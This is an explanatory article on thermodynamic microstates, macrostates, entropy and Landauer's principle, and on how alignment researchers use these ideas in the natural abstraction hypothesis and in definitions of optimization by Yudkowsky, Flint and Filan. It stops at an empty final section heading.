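# Thermodynamic macrostates and microstates in natural abstraction and optimization theory

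## Microstates, macrostates and entropy

Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of gases, liquids and solids by the motion of their molecules. A microstate is a complete description of a physical system, which for a gas in a box means the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is the set of all microstates with the same values of some chosen coarse variables, such as total energy, volume and number of molecules.

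A microstate takes far more numbers to specify than a macrostate. The state of one molecule takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its motion, and Frigg and Werndl, in *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, put the number of molecules in a typical sample on the order of 6 × 10²³. A microstate of such a gas is therefore a list of more than 3 × 10²⁴ numbers, compared with three for the macrostate. Most changes to the microstate leave the macrostate the same. For example, two molecules can trade places and velocities, or one can slow down while another speeds up by just enough to keep the total energy constant.

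Every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, so the macrostates partition the set of microstates. The pressure of a gas, for example, cannot change unless the position or momentum of at least one molecule changes (*Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023).

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have borrowed the distinction between microstates and macrostates to describe concepts and optimization. John Wentworth takes the macrostate of a gas as his model of a concept that any capable mind would use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alex Flint define optimization in terms of how small a set of states a system reaches.

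### Counting with ten coins

For example, a microstate of ten coins in a row specifies whether each coin shows heads or tails, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, microstates. We can define the macrostate as the number of heads.

| Heads | Microstates | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 7.98 |
| 6 (or 4) | 210 | 7.71 |
| 7 (or 3) | 120 | 6.91 |
| 8 (or 2) | 45 | 5.49 |
| 9 (or 1) | 10 | 3.32 |
| 10 (or 0) | 1 | 0 |

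The right-hand column is the Boltzmann entropy, the logarithm of the number of microstates in a macrostate. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* interprets the entropy in bits as the number of yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining possibilities, needed to identify the microstate. Someone who knows only that five of the ten coins show heads needs about eight questions, while someone who knows that all ten do needs none. Physicists write the same quantity as S = k ln W, where W is the number of microstates and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so one bit equals k ln 2.

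Because the positions and velocities of its particles vary continuously, the microstates of a gas cannot be counted. A measure, which assigns a size to sets of states, replaces the count. For a gas, the usual measure is volume in the space whose coordinates are the positions and momenta of all the particles.

Five heads accounts for just under a quarter of the arrangements of ten coins. Large systems are far more lopsided. Fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ arrangements of a million coins has a share of heads outside 49 to 51 percent. Something similar usually holds for a gas. Its total energy is a conserved quantity, meaning that it stays the same as long as the gas is isolated. According to *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019), a single macrostate, thermal equilibrium, typically fills more than 99.99 percent of the volume of microstates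 with a given energy. In some magnets, however, two equally large macrostates together fill most of the volume.

The Gibbs–Shannon entropy of a probability distribution over microstates is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all microstates, where p is the probability of each. If the distribution is uniform over the W microstates of one macrostate, the sum is log₂ W, which equals the Boltzmann entropy.

### The second law from three assumptions

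The second law of thermodynamics holds that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Generalized Stat Mech*, derive it for Boltzmann entropy by counting alone. They make three assumptions:

1. Microstates evolve reversibly, so that no two different microstates ever evolve into the same one.
2. The macrostate at any time is a function of the microstate at that time.
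3. Macrostates evolve deterministically: the present macrostate settles which macrostate comes next.

If a system's present macrostate contains W microstates, then by the first assumption these evolve into W distinct microstates a moment later. By the second assumption, each of these belongs to exactly one macrostate, and by the third, they all belong to the same one. That later macrostate therefore contains at least W microstates, so its entropy is at least log₂ W. It contains more than W, and entropy rises, only if another macrostate also evolves into it.

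If a machine always turned five heads into nine, it would send 252 arrangements to only 10, so at least one of the 10 would be reached from 26 or more different arrangements. Reversibility rules this out. For a gas, the argument requires slightly more than reversibility, because we measure sets of microstates by volume instead of counting their members. A rule that halved every coordinate would never merge two microstates, but it would still shrink every set. Liouville's theorem, a standard result of mechanics, excludes such a rule because it shows that the motion of an isolated system preserves the volume of any set of microstates.

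The proof does not rely on equilibrium, equally probable microstates or conservation of energy, and its conclusion is correspondingly modest. If someone opens a valve between a full half of a container and an empty half, the proof guarantees that the entropy will not fall, but predicting that the gas will fill both halves requires statistical assumptions, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

The same argument applies to a heat engine built out of random bits, which behave like coins. A "hot" pool contains a vast number of coins, 20 percent of them heads, and a "cold" pool has 10 percent heads. A third pool, for work, starts with no heads and takes them in a fixed order, so it has only one possible arrangement for each number of heads. The total number of heads stays constant, as energy does in a real engine. Removing a head from the hot pool divides the number of arrangements there by about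 four, a loss of 2 bits. Adding one to the cold pool multiplies the arrangements there by about nine, a gain of 3.17 bits, while adding one to the work pool gains nothing. To make up for the loss, at least 2/3.17, or 63 percent, of the heads removed from the hot pool must go to the cold pool, so at most 37 percent can become work. The textbook formula for the efficiency of heat engines gives the same limit.

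Physicists knew the core of the derivation long before 2024. In *H-Theorems from Autonomous Equations*, De Roeck, Maes and Netočný trace it through earlier literature and show that the third assumption is too strong to take literally. If macrostates followed one another with perfect determinism under a fixed partition, they would never get smaller, and in a finite system the sequence would have to return to a macrostate it had already visited. Since entropy could not fall along the way, it would have to be constant around this loop. No macrostate outside the loop could lead into it, because the macrostates in the loop would have to grow to hold it. Exact determinism thus gives a second law under which entropy never rises.

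This does not apply to real gases, because determinism holds only for nearly all of their microstates. If the velocity of every molecule were reversed in a gas that had just spread through a box, the gas would contract again. Josef Loschmidt raised this objection in 1876, and it proves that some microstates lead to lower entropy. Goldstein and colleagues reply that such microstates are rare. The macrostates smaller than a given one usually have far less combined volume than it does, so only a tiny fraction of its microstates could end up in them. For 10²⁰ molecules, De Roeck and colleagues estimate that one macrostate can exceed another in volume by a factor of e to the power 10²⁰. The reply is convincing, but it reintroduces statistics, because it assumes that we can expect not to encounter microstates from a set of tiny volume. Wentworth and Lorell concede that approximation would probably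 require this.

Determinism also depends on the choice of coarse variables. A damped pendulum passes most points in both directions, so its position alone does not determine where it goes next, and an entropy computed from position alone rises and falls as it swings. De Roeck and colleagues note that the entropy increases steadily again once the variables include the rate of change.

### Measurement and Maxwell's demon

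Wentworth and Lorell note one large exception to the third assumption, which fails whenever a macroscopic device measures a microstate. A Geiger counter clicks or stays silent because of a single atom, and no earlier macrostate determines which. Suppose five of the ten coins show heads, and a camera reads the first coin and displays the result on a screen. The screen is now one of the coarse variables, so the old macrostate of 252 arrangements splits into two of 126, one for each result. Either way, the entropy drops from 7.98 bits to 6.98.

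James Clerk Maxwell had described the extreme case in an 1867 letter to the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, which *Maxwell's Demon* (Kastner, 2026) quotes. Two vessels of gas, A and B, share a wall with a small hole, and a being who can see individual molecules opens and closes the hole with a weightless slide. It lets slow molecules pass from A to B and fast ones from B to A. Each vessel ends up with as many molecules as before, but A has become hotter and B colder, and nobody has done any work. Maxwell called the being "very observant and neat-fingered", and later writers called it a demon. An engine could run on the temperature difference, and the demon could then restore that difference without doing work.

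In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle of Maxwell's demon to one molecule and one bit of information. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) describes the cycle. A chamber at temperature T contains a single molecule. The operator finds out which half it is in and inserts a wall attached to a weight. The molecule then pushes the wall back across the chamber, which lifts the weight. This does kT ln 2 of work, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, using only heat from the surroundings. Szilard thought that some step in the cycle had to create entropy to compensate, but he did not establish which.

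### The cost of erasing a bit

The most widely accepted answer starts from the principle, proposed by IBM physicist Rolf Landauer in 1961, that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) estimates that practical computers use around a billion times more.

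Landauer's principle follows from the same counting as the second law. A memory cell holds 0 or 1, and each value is a macrostate with many microstates. Erasure turns either value into 0. Under reversible dynamics, the microstates that began as 1 cannot merge with those that began as 0, yet the cell has room for only one of the two groups, so the surroundings must end in different microstates for each group. If the surroundings finish in the same macrostate whichever value the cell held, that macrostate must contain at least twice as many microstates as the one they started in, so their entropy rises by at least one bit, or k ln 2. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, adds that the entropy usually leaves as heat but can take other forms, such as disorder in the arrangement of nearby parts.

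Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, measured the work needed to erase one bit. They kept a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across in water and steered it with electric forces that imitated two wells separated by a barrier, one well for each value of the bit. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells so that the particle always finished on the right, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. Slower cycles took less work. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the predicted kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. Without the tilt, the particle could finish on either side, so nothing was erased, and the average work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Single cycles sometimes took less work than Landauer's limit, so the bound applies to the average.

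In 1982, Bennett used the principle to argue that the demon can't violate the second law. He argued that a measurement need not dissipate any energy, since it can reversibly copy the molecule's position into a blank memory. But the demon must erase that record before the next cycle. In Szilard's engine, the erasure takes kT ln 2 of work, exactly as much as the engine gained from the molecule's push.

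Several authors dispute that account. Kastner argues from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that the dissipation comes from measurement after all. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), Norton considers talk of information a distraction and argues that most of the entropy at molecular scales comes from suppressing thermal fluctuations, which the standard account leaves out. He and John Earman had earlier objected that a principle derived from the second law cannot be used to defend that law. Bennett considers this the objection with the most merit and grants that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but he thinks it is worth having for what it explains. There is less dispute that erasure requires a minimum dissipation. Norton also finds a positive minimum for any erasure that leaves the surroundings in the same state regardless of the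 bit's original value. He finds none when a trace of that value remains outside the memory, but in that case the bit has been moved rather than destroyed.

Wentworth and Lorell treat Landauer's principle as a replacement for their third assumption, requiring that the number of possible macrostates never grow instead of that macrostates be deterministic. They point out that this requirement also fails in nature, because when crystals form in a solution, the orientation of each one becomes a coarse variable that the clear liquid did not have. Since nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, they suppose that some version of the second law holds in practice, but they leave open which one.

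## Wentworth's view: the macrostate of a gas as a natural abstraction

The energy, volume and number of molecules of a gas tell an engineer nearly everything useful about it, although its microstate runs to more than 10²⁴ numbers. Wentworth conjectures that most physical systems have a short summary of this kind, and that human concepts are mostly such summaries. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the conjecture into three claims:

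1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

"Far away" can mean distant in space or much later in time. A gear, for example, consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and hopes that theorems can establish much of the third.

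The hypothesis matters for AI because people care about trees, cars and other people, not arrangements of particles. An AI system could in principle predict the world as well as we do using concepts that have no counterpart in ours. It would then be unclear how to tell it what we want or how to interpret its internal representations. If the hypothesis is true, many kinds of AI system will learn roughly our concepts by modelling the same world, and a theory of natural abstractions would help us find those concepts inside a system and translate them.

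### Why only conserved quantities stay predictable

Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) distinguishes two ways of studying the question. In a "mind-first" approach, researchers train neural networks on data from the physical world and look for what the networks' internal representations have in common. In a "territory-first" approach, they look for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries uniquely suitable, whoever is doing the summarizing. Wentworth's main example of the territory-first approach is a gas. He argues that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all describe it by its energy, volume and number of molecules because of how gases behave. Critics reply that an observer still has to choose the coarse variables.

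Nate Soares, who had worked on a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the argument with a single molecule. He imagines numbering the molecules of a gas in a box, measuring their positions and velocities as precisely as possible, and trying to predict the velocity of molecule #57 a long time later.

When two molecules collide, a tiny error in predicting where they touch becomes a larger error in the directions they leave in, and a still larger one in where each hits the next molecule. If every collision multiplied the error by ten, a measurement accurate to twenty decimal places would be useless for prediction after about twenty collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air collides several billion times a second. Better instruments would hardly help, since ten more decimal places would extend the prediction by only about ten collisions.

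Reversible dynamics never merge two microstates, so the information from the original measurement is preserved, but it stops being useful. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, also by Wentworth, explains why. At first we know the leading digits of each position and nothing about the digits far behind them. The motion mixes the two until we know a lot about how the leading and trailing digits relate to one another but almost nothing about either alone. Similarly, learning that two hidden coins landed the same way up gives us a full bit of information but doesn't help us guess the first coin.

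An error in our estimate of an isolated gas's total energy does not grow, because a collision passes energy from one molecule to another and leaves the sum unchanged. If the error is one percent now, it is still one percent a year later. The same is true of errors in the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The best remaining forecast is the most uncertain distribution given those three quantities, known as the Boltzmann distribution. For particle #57, it gives a bell curve for the velocity in each direction, whose width depends only on the temperature and the molecule's mass.

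Even a superintelligence has instruments of finite precision, so it would use the same bell curve. Soares describes a forecaster who improves while working out the physics, reaches the bell curve, and then gains nothing from further intelligence short of a perfect simulation of the whole gas. A smarter forecaster would not find another quantity, beyond energy, that improves the forecast. This applies only to forecasts far enough ahead, since a sound wave crossing the box, for example, stays predictable for a while before it dissipates as heat.

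### Fifty unknown bits out of a million

*Maybe Insensitive Functions* also argues that this sort of unpredictability is normal. Take a function with a million input bits and one output bit, chosen by flipping a coin for the output of every possible input. Suppose we know the function and all but 50 of the input bits. How much do we know about the output?

The 50 missing bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, about 10¹⁵, and an independent coin flip determined the output for each. The share of ones among these outputs typically differs from one half by about 2⁻²⁶, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Only this difference helps us predict the output. The information it gives us grows with its square and comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits on average. Each further unknown bit halves this average.

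Nearly all functions of many inputs are hard to predict when some of the inputs are unknown, so a quantity that we can predict from incomplete data must be unusually insensitive to most of its inputs. Wentworth gives the example of majority votes in computer science, where a few missing ballots rarely change the result. The total energy of a gas is similar because it is a sum over all the molecules, and leaving out 50 of them makes almost no difference.

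This argument applies to gases only by analogy. The laws of motion are not a random function, and Wentworth claims only that their long-range predictions become sensitive in very roughly the same way. He also has no general definition of an insensitive quantity and presents finding one as an open problem.

### A test on a linear network

In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), Wentworth tested abstractability on an artificial system simple enough to analyse with ordinary matrix algebra. He generated a network of 50,000 variables laid out on a plane and linked to their neighbours. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables that fed into it, plus random noise. He then picked neighbourhoods of roughly 110 variables each, far apart from one another, and asked how many numbers it takes to summarize the information in one neighbourhood that is relevant to another.

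In such a system, the covariances between the two neighbourhoods determine the number of summary variables. Singular value decomposition breaks the table of covariances into separate patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. The number of summary variables is the number of patterns with a singular value above zero. The first four singular values, relative to the largest, were as follows.

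| Pattern | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.078 |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

Wentworth does not trust values below about 10⁻⁸ of the largest, because rounding errors can produce them. By that criterion, three variables summarize the first neighbourhood, and a looser count gives at most eight. The summary was nearly the same whichever of two distant neighbourhoods he compared the first one with. The first two summary variables from one comparison matched those from the other with correlations of around 0.996.

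When Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood, the number of variables on its edge grew but the size of the summary stayed flat. The summary is therefore not just a list of the edge variables. Such a list would have been enough, because in a network with only local links, everything that leaves a neighbourhood passes through the variables on its edge.

The result is encouraging for abstractability but provides little evidence about the other two claims, because the variables don't correspond to any human concepts. It also depends on the network's layout. In networks where any two points are only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and agreed less reliably with one another. Wentworth thinks physical systems rarely have this layout, because physical influences travel through space.

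A more serious limitation is that noise rather than chaos removed the details in this experiment, so it did not test the mechanism that makes energy special in a gas. Wentworth had hoped to cover chaotic systems by treating small regions of them as linear, but he abandoned the plan within six months. Chaos comes from trajectories that leave a region and later return close to where they started, which no approximation confined to that region can capture.

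### The Telephone Theorem and the infinite case

In August 2021 Wentworth extended the gas argument to systems in general with *The Telephone Theorem*. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The players can stand for the microstates of a gas at successive moments, or for successive layers of air between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer.

The proof begins with mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. No step down the line can add information about the original message, so the mutual information with that message never rises. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, each step preserves almost all the information that is left. Wentworth then shows that a step preserves information perfectly only if some quantity computed from one layer always equals some quantity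 computed from the next. In a gas, energy is such a quantity, because it is the same from one moment to the next. Over a long enough line, any information not carried by such quantities is lost.

The equality need only become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first one, then two more to match each of those, and keeps going, making a small random error with each cut. No single string is a faithful copy, but the errors cancel in the average as the generations grow, so the average length changes less and less and continues to carry information about the first string.

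Soares reviewed this work in March 2023. He sympathized with the aim but was disappointed by the mathematics. His main complaint was that the theorem describes only an infinite sequence of variables. He had constructed an example where the information in the infinite case was not the limit of the information in longer and longer finite cases, so the theorem did not even give an approximation for a finite system. The world contains only finitely many windows, and he could not see how the theorem applied to the concept of a window. He did not need the theorem for energy, since physicists already know how to find conserved quantities in well-behaved systems.

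The same month, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results and criticized them on similar grounds. They added that the Telephone Theorem does not limit the size of the surviving summary. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the whole message survives and the theorem still holds. The theorem therefore does not support abstractability, which requires the summary to be small.

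Wentworth agreed that the theory needed finite approximations and said he had underestimated how hard they would be to get. He also withdrew his suggestion that equalities between layers imply small summaries, an idea he had carried over from his intuitions about physics.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use a different argument that doesn't need an infinite sequence. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same two variables, X₁ and X₂, such as the microstates of two well-separated chunks of a gas. Each model contains a latent variable, which the agent infers instead of observing directly. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever latent variable Bob uses.

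A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know its value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning more about one tells us nothing further about the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone reveals its value, and so does X₂ alone.

The central theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines every variable satisfying redundancy. To prove the exact case, let M be the mediating variable and R the redundant one, and fix the value of M. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, but we can compute R from either one and always get the same result. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So R has only one possible value for each value of M, which means that M determines R.

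If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so Bob's variable determines it if his mediates. The converse also holds. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his variable, which mediates because nothing remains for X₂ to correlate with once he knows X₁, or he could choose X₂. For either choice to determine Alice's variable, X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the only mediating variables that any mediating variable Bob chooses is guaranteed to determine.

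The theorem's guarantee applies only if Bob divides the gas into the same X₁ and X₂ as Alice, makes the same predictions about them, and has a latent variable that accounts for all of the dependence between them.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. In a monatomic gas at equilibrium, a chunk of 10¹⁸ molecules would fill a cube a little over three millimetres wide at room conditions. The average energy of N such molecules fluctuates by a fraction √(2/(3N)), so either of two such chunks determines the temperature to about one part in a billion. Temperature therefore very nearly satisfies the redundancy condition. It also satisfies the mediation condition, because chaos leaves the chunks with no other lasting information in common. An alien physicist who models the two chunks as well as we do must then have some variable from which we could calculate the temperature.

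The qualifier "very nearly" is needed because temperature is continuous and no chunk reveals all of its digits. If we round the temperature coarsely, the two chunks still share information about the dropped digits, which weakens mediation. Finer rounding weakens redundancy, because the chunks sometimes give different last digits. Larger chunks do not remove this trade-off, which leaves an error of about one bit. That is small compared with the roughly 30 bits needed to state a temperature to one part in a billion.

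For approximate cases, Wentworth and Lorell prove that once we know the mediating variable, our remaining uncertainty about the redundant one, in bits, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In their example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches almost always favour the same side unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other batch's median is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the median by at most about 0.12 bits, compared with a full bit for someone who knows nothing.

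Conservation alone does not guarantee that a quantity satisfies the two conditions. A reader of *Maybe Insensitive Functions* proposed the example of a long row of random bits whose law of motion flips an even number of bits at every step. The row's parity, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, never changes. Redundancy across the bits fails because someone who sees all but one of them cannot tell the parity. Mediation also fails because the parity and all the other bits together determine the last bit. Parity does satisfy both conditions between the whole row now and the whole row much later. Temperature in an isolated gas approximately satisfies them over space as well as time, so it is a better model for a concept that observers in different places could share.

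### From gases to trees and windows

The 2025 theorems answer the part of Soares's objection that concerned infinity. They apply to two finite variables and give explicit error bounds, which the coin example shows can be small enough to be useful. The proven bounds get worse as the number of variables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the variables into a few big chunks, as with the two batches of flips.

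The theorems do not answer the part about windows, because they describe what follows if a natural latent exists, and often none does. For example, three flips of a coin with unknown bias have no natural latent, because three flips are far too few to reveal the bias, and nothing else that a single flip reveals makes the other flips independent. An exact natural latent requires two parts of the world that are independent apart from one quantity on which they always agree. A gas in equilibrium nearly meets this condition. A tree is not in equilibrium, and a single atom from it could as easily have come from a window frame. To find a natural latent for a tree, one would have to choose chunks large enough to reveal that they belong to a tree and then check that they have little else in common. Wentworth and Lorell have not done this calculation for trees or windows, and they discuss even the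 gas informally.

A mind can also have a variable that determines the temperature without having the concept of temperature. If Bob tracks the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk, his variable determines the temperature, but he may never have calculated it. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a mind with limited memory or bandwidth will tend to represent it. This is plausible, and convergence depends on it, but they offer it as an intuition, not a theorem.

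In *The Plan*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a first foothold. They indicate which variables should appear in a law such as the gas law, but not what the law is or how a mind would store the variables. He considers the mind-first side of the problem even less developed. One reader objected there that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI system would not arrive at them by studying the physical world, however natural the concept of energy is. Soares's guess is similar. He expects that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, it will also include a great many other abstractions, and he thinks a mind's architecture, training and goals will determine which of them it uses.

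## Yudkowsky's and Flint's views: optimization as reaching a small set of states

Wentworth uses macrostates to describe what a mind would learn about the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, use sets of states to describe how a mind or machine changes the world. Both start from the observation that optimization leads to outcomes that would almost never happen by chance. Randomly arranged bricks and timber almost never form a house, but builders reliably turn them into one.

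### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, expresses this improbability as a number. The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a measure, which gives the size of any set of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can count those ranked at least as high as the one achieved and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would do at least as well. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of one over this chance. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when the chance is tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to match a play by Shakespeare.

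Suppose someone wants as many heads as possible from ten coins and gets nine. Ten arrangements have exactly nine heads and one has ten, so 11 of the 1,024 arrangements are at least as good. The optimization power is log₂(1,024/11), or 6.54 bits.

| Heads | Arrangements at least as good | Optimization power in bits | Boltzmann entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.54 | 3.32 |
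| 8 | 56 | 4.19 | 5.49 |
| 7 | 176 | 2.54 | 6.91 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.68 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 0.001 | 3.32 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

Boltzmann's count for nine heads includes only the ten arrangements with exactly nine heads. One head also has ten arrangements, so it has the same entropy, regardless of anyone's preferences. Optimization power depends on how outcomes are ranked by preference, so the scores for one head and nine heads would be swapped for someone who preferred tails.

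The set of outcomes ranked at least as high corresponds to a macrostate, although Yudkowsky does not use the word. The set "nine or more heads" has an entropy of log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, which is 6.54 bits less than the 10 bits for all the arrangements. Yudkowsky thus describes optimization power as negentropy, or missing entropy, relative to a preference ordering. Unlike ordinary macrostates, these sets overlap, since every arrangement with nine or more heads also has eight or more.

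A high score can also come from luck. A random throw of the ten coins scores 1.08 bits on average, and about one throw in a hundred scores 6.54 or more. Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence of an optimizer because it measures how surprising the outcome would be without one. One reader objected that the strength of the evidence also depends on what an optimizer would have done. If every plausible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer. The objection is correct, so we cannot determine from the score alone whether anything was optimizing.

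We also cannot choose the preference ordering after seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. But specifying which sequence the mind wanted also takes 30 bits, so positing such a mind explains nothing. Yudkowsky therefore requires that describing a mind's goal and power shorten the overall description of what happens, and that no description without goals be better. For example, if a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads does not improve the description.

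### The switch and the waste heat

Yudkowsky points out that entropy relative to a preference ordering can easily fall, whereas the second law prevents total thermodynamic entropy from falling. He imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows whether it is set to 1 or 0, and someone forces it to 1. Two possible positions have become one, so, by Landauer's principle, a bit of entropy must go elsewhere. A photon of waste heat, radiated into space, could carry it away. Total entropy has not fallen, but the entropy of the things people care about has fallen by one bit, because they care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon.

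Someone who cared as much about the photon's state as about the switch would have gained nothing, because the uncertainty would only have moved from one thing they cared about to another. Yudkowsky concludes that optimization depends on dividing the world into variables we care about and variables we don't. If we had what he calls "maxentropy preferences", which make no such division, the second law would prevent us from optimizing.

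Counting states supports this conclusion only when the starting state is unknown. If we know that ten coins all show tails, turning them all to heads scores the full 10 bits. But this changes one known state into another, so no entropy has to move elsewhere. A person who cared about every particle in the universe could still prefer the result. The second law limits how far we can narrow down an uncertain situation, which is only part of what optimization power measures.

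### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by how a physical system behaves, without referring to preferences. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a target configuration set from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. For a ball in a valley, the basin contains every position on the slopes and the target is the bottom. If we push the ball partway back up, it rolls down again.

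Flint's main computational example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of two. The slope of this quantity is 4x(x² − 2), and the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess at every step. From a guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. Close to the answer, each step removes about 1.6 percent of the remaining error.

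If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program adjusts the new number and still arrives at the square root of two. Flint stresses that this is unusual, since most programs give a wrong answer or crash when someone changes a variable mid-calculation.

Flint describes the basin as every number that the computer can represent, but for this program it is narrower. Any positive guess below about 15.8 leads to the right answer. Small negative guesses lead to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 0 never moves. A guess of 30 overshoots further with every step. The program is also robust only to changes in the guess, and changes to its instructions would probably break it.

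Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree. A robot in the valley could carry the ball over obstacles that would otherwise stop it from reaching the bottom. The robot also introduces new weaknesses, because changing a single bit in its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

Balls bouncing around a billiard table do not form an optimizing system. If we move one of them a few inches while they are in motion, they come to rest in a different arrangement, and nothing brings them back to the original one. A satellite isn't an optimizing system either, because a push puts it in a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

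The universe is a harder case because it does tend towards a particular set of states, those of maximum entropy. But nearly all possible states are at or close to maximum entropy, so the target is almost as large as the basin. Flint concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. For example, if equilibrium fills 99.99 percent of the volume of microstates available to an isolated gas, going from anywhere in that volume to equilibrium narrows the possibilities by less than 0.00015 bits.

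### The bottle cap and the liver

A system can keep matter in a very small set of states without optimizing anything. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), considers definitions that call something an optimizer of a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing were absent or behaved randomly. His first counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Much of the water would evaporate or spill without the cap, but the cap is only a rigid piece of material.

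The smallness of the set of states reached can, on its own, be a badly misleading measure of optimization, as a rough count of molecular positions suggests. Half a litre of water contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules. If each could otherwise be anywhere in a room 100,000 times the size of the bottle, being in the bottle counts for about 17 bits per molecule, or almost 3 × 10²⁶ bits in total. Getting every letter right in a book of a million letters counts for fewer than 5 million bits.

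Filan acknowledges that Yudkowsky's full definition excludes the cap, because we can describe the cap more simply as a rigid object of a certain shape. He is uneasy about excluding things for that reason, because he thinks a system whose code lets us predict its mistakes should still count as an optimizer, even if we no longer need to mention its goals. He therefore adds a second counterexample, his own liver, which has no simple description. Without his liver he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher than it would otherwise be, but it still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

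In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later argued that the same kind of definition also misses genuine optimizers. An example would be a chess program with an equally good backup that takes over whenever the first program is missing. Removing the first program wouldn't change the result, even though it chooses every move when it is present.

Flint excludes the bottle cap because its basin is no larger than its target. The water stays in the bottle only if it starts there, and if we put one molecule outside, nothing brings it back. A reader of Filan's post had suggested a similar test, imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing equipment. This cap would stay on the bottle in far more circumstances than an ordinary one, including when people were trying to remove it.

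Flint replies that, in the liver example, the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that we should not expect to find one part that does the optimizing. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This avoids the absurd answer, but Filan wanted to tell from a program's code, before running it, whether the program would optimize, and Flint's definition refers only to how a system behaves from different starting points. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that met his requirement.

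### How the two definitions differ

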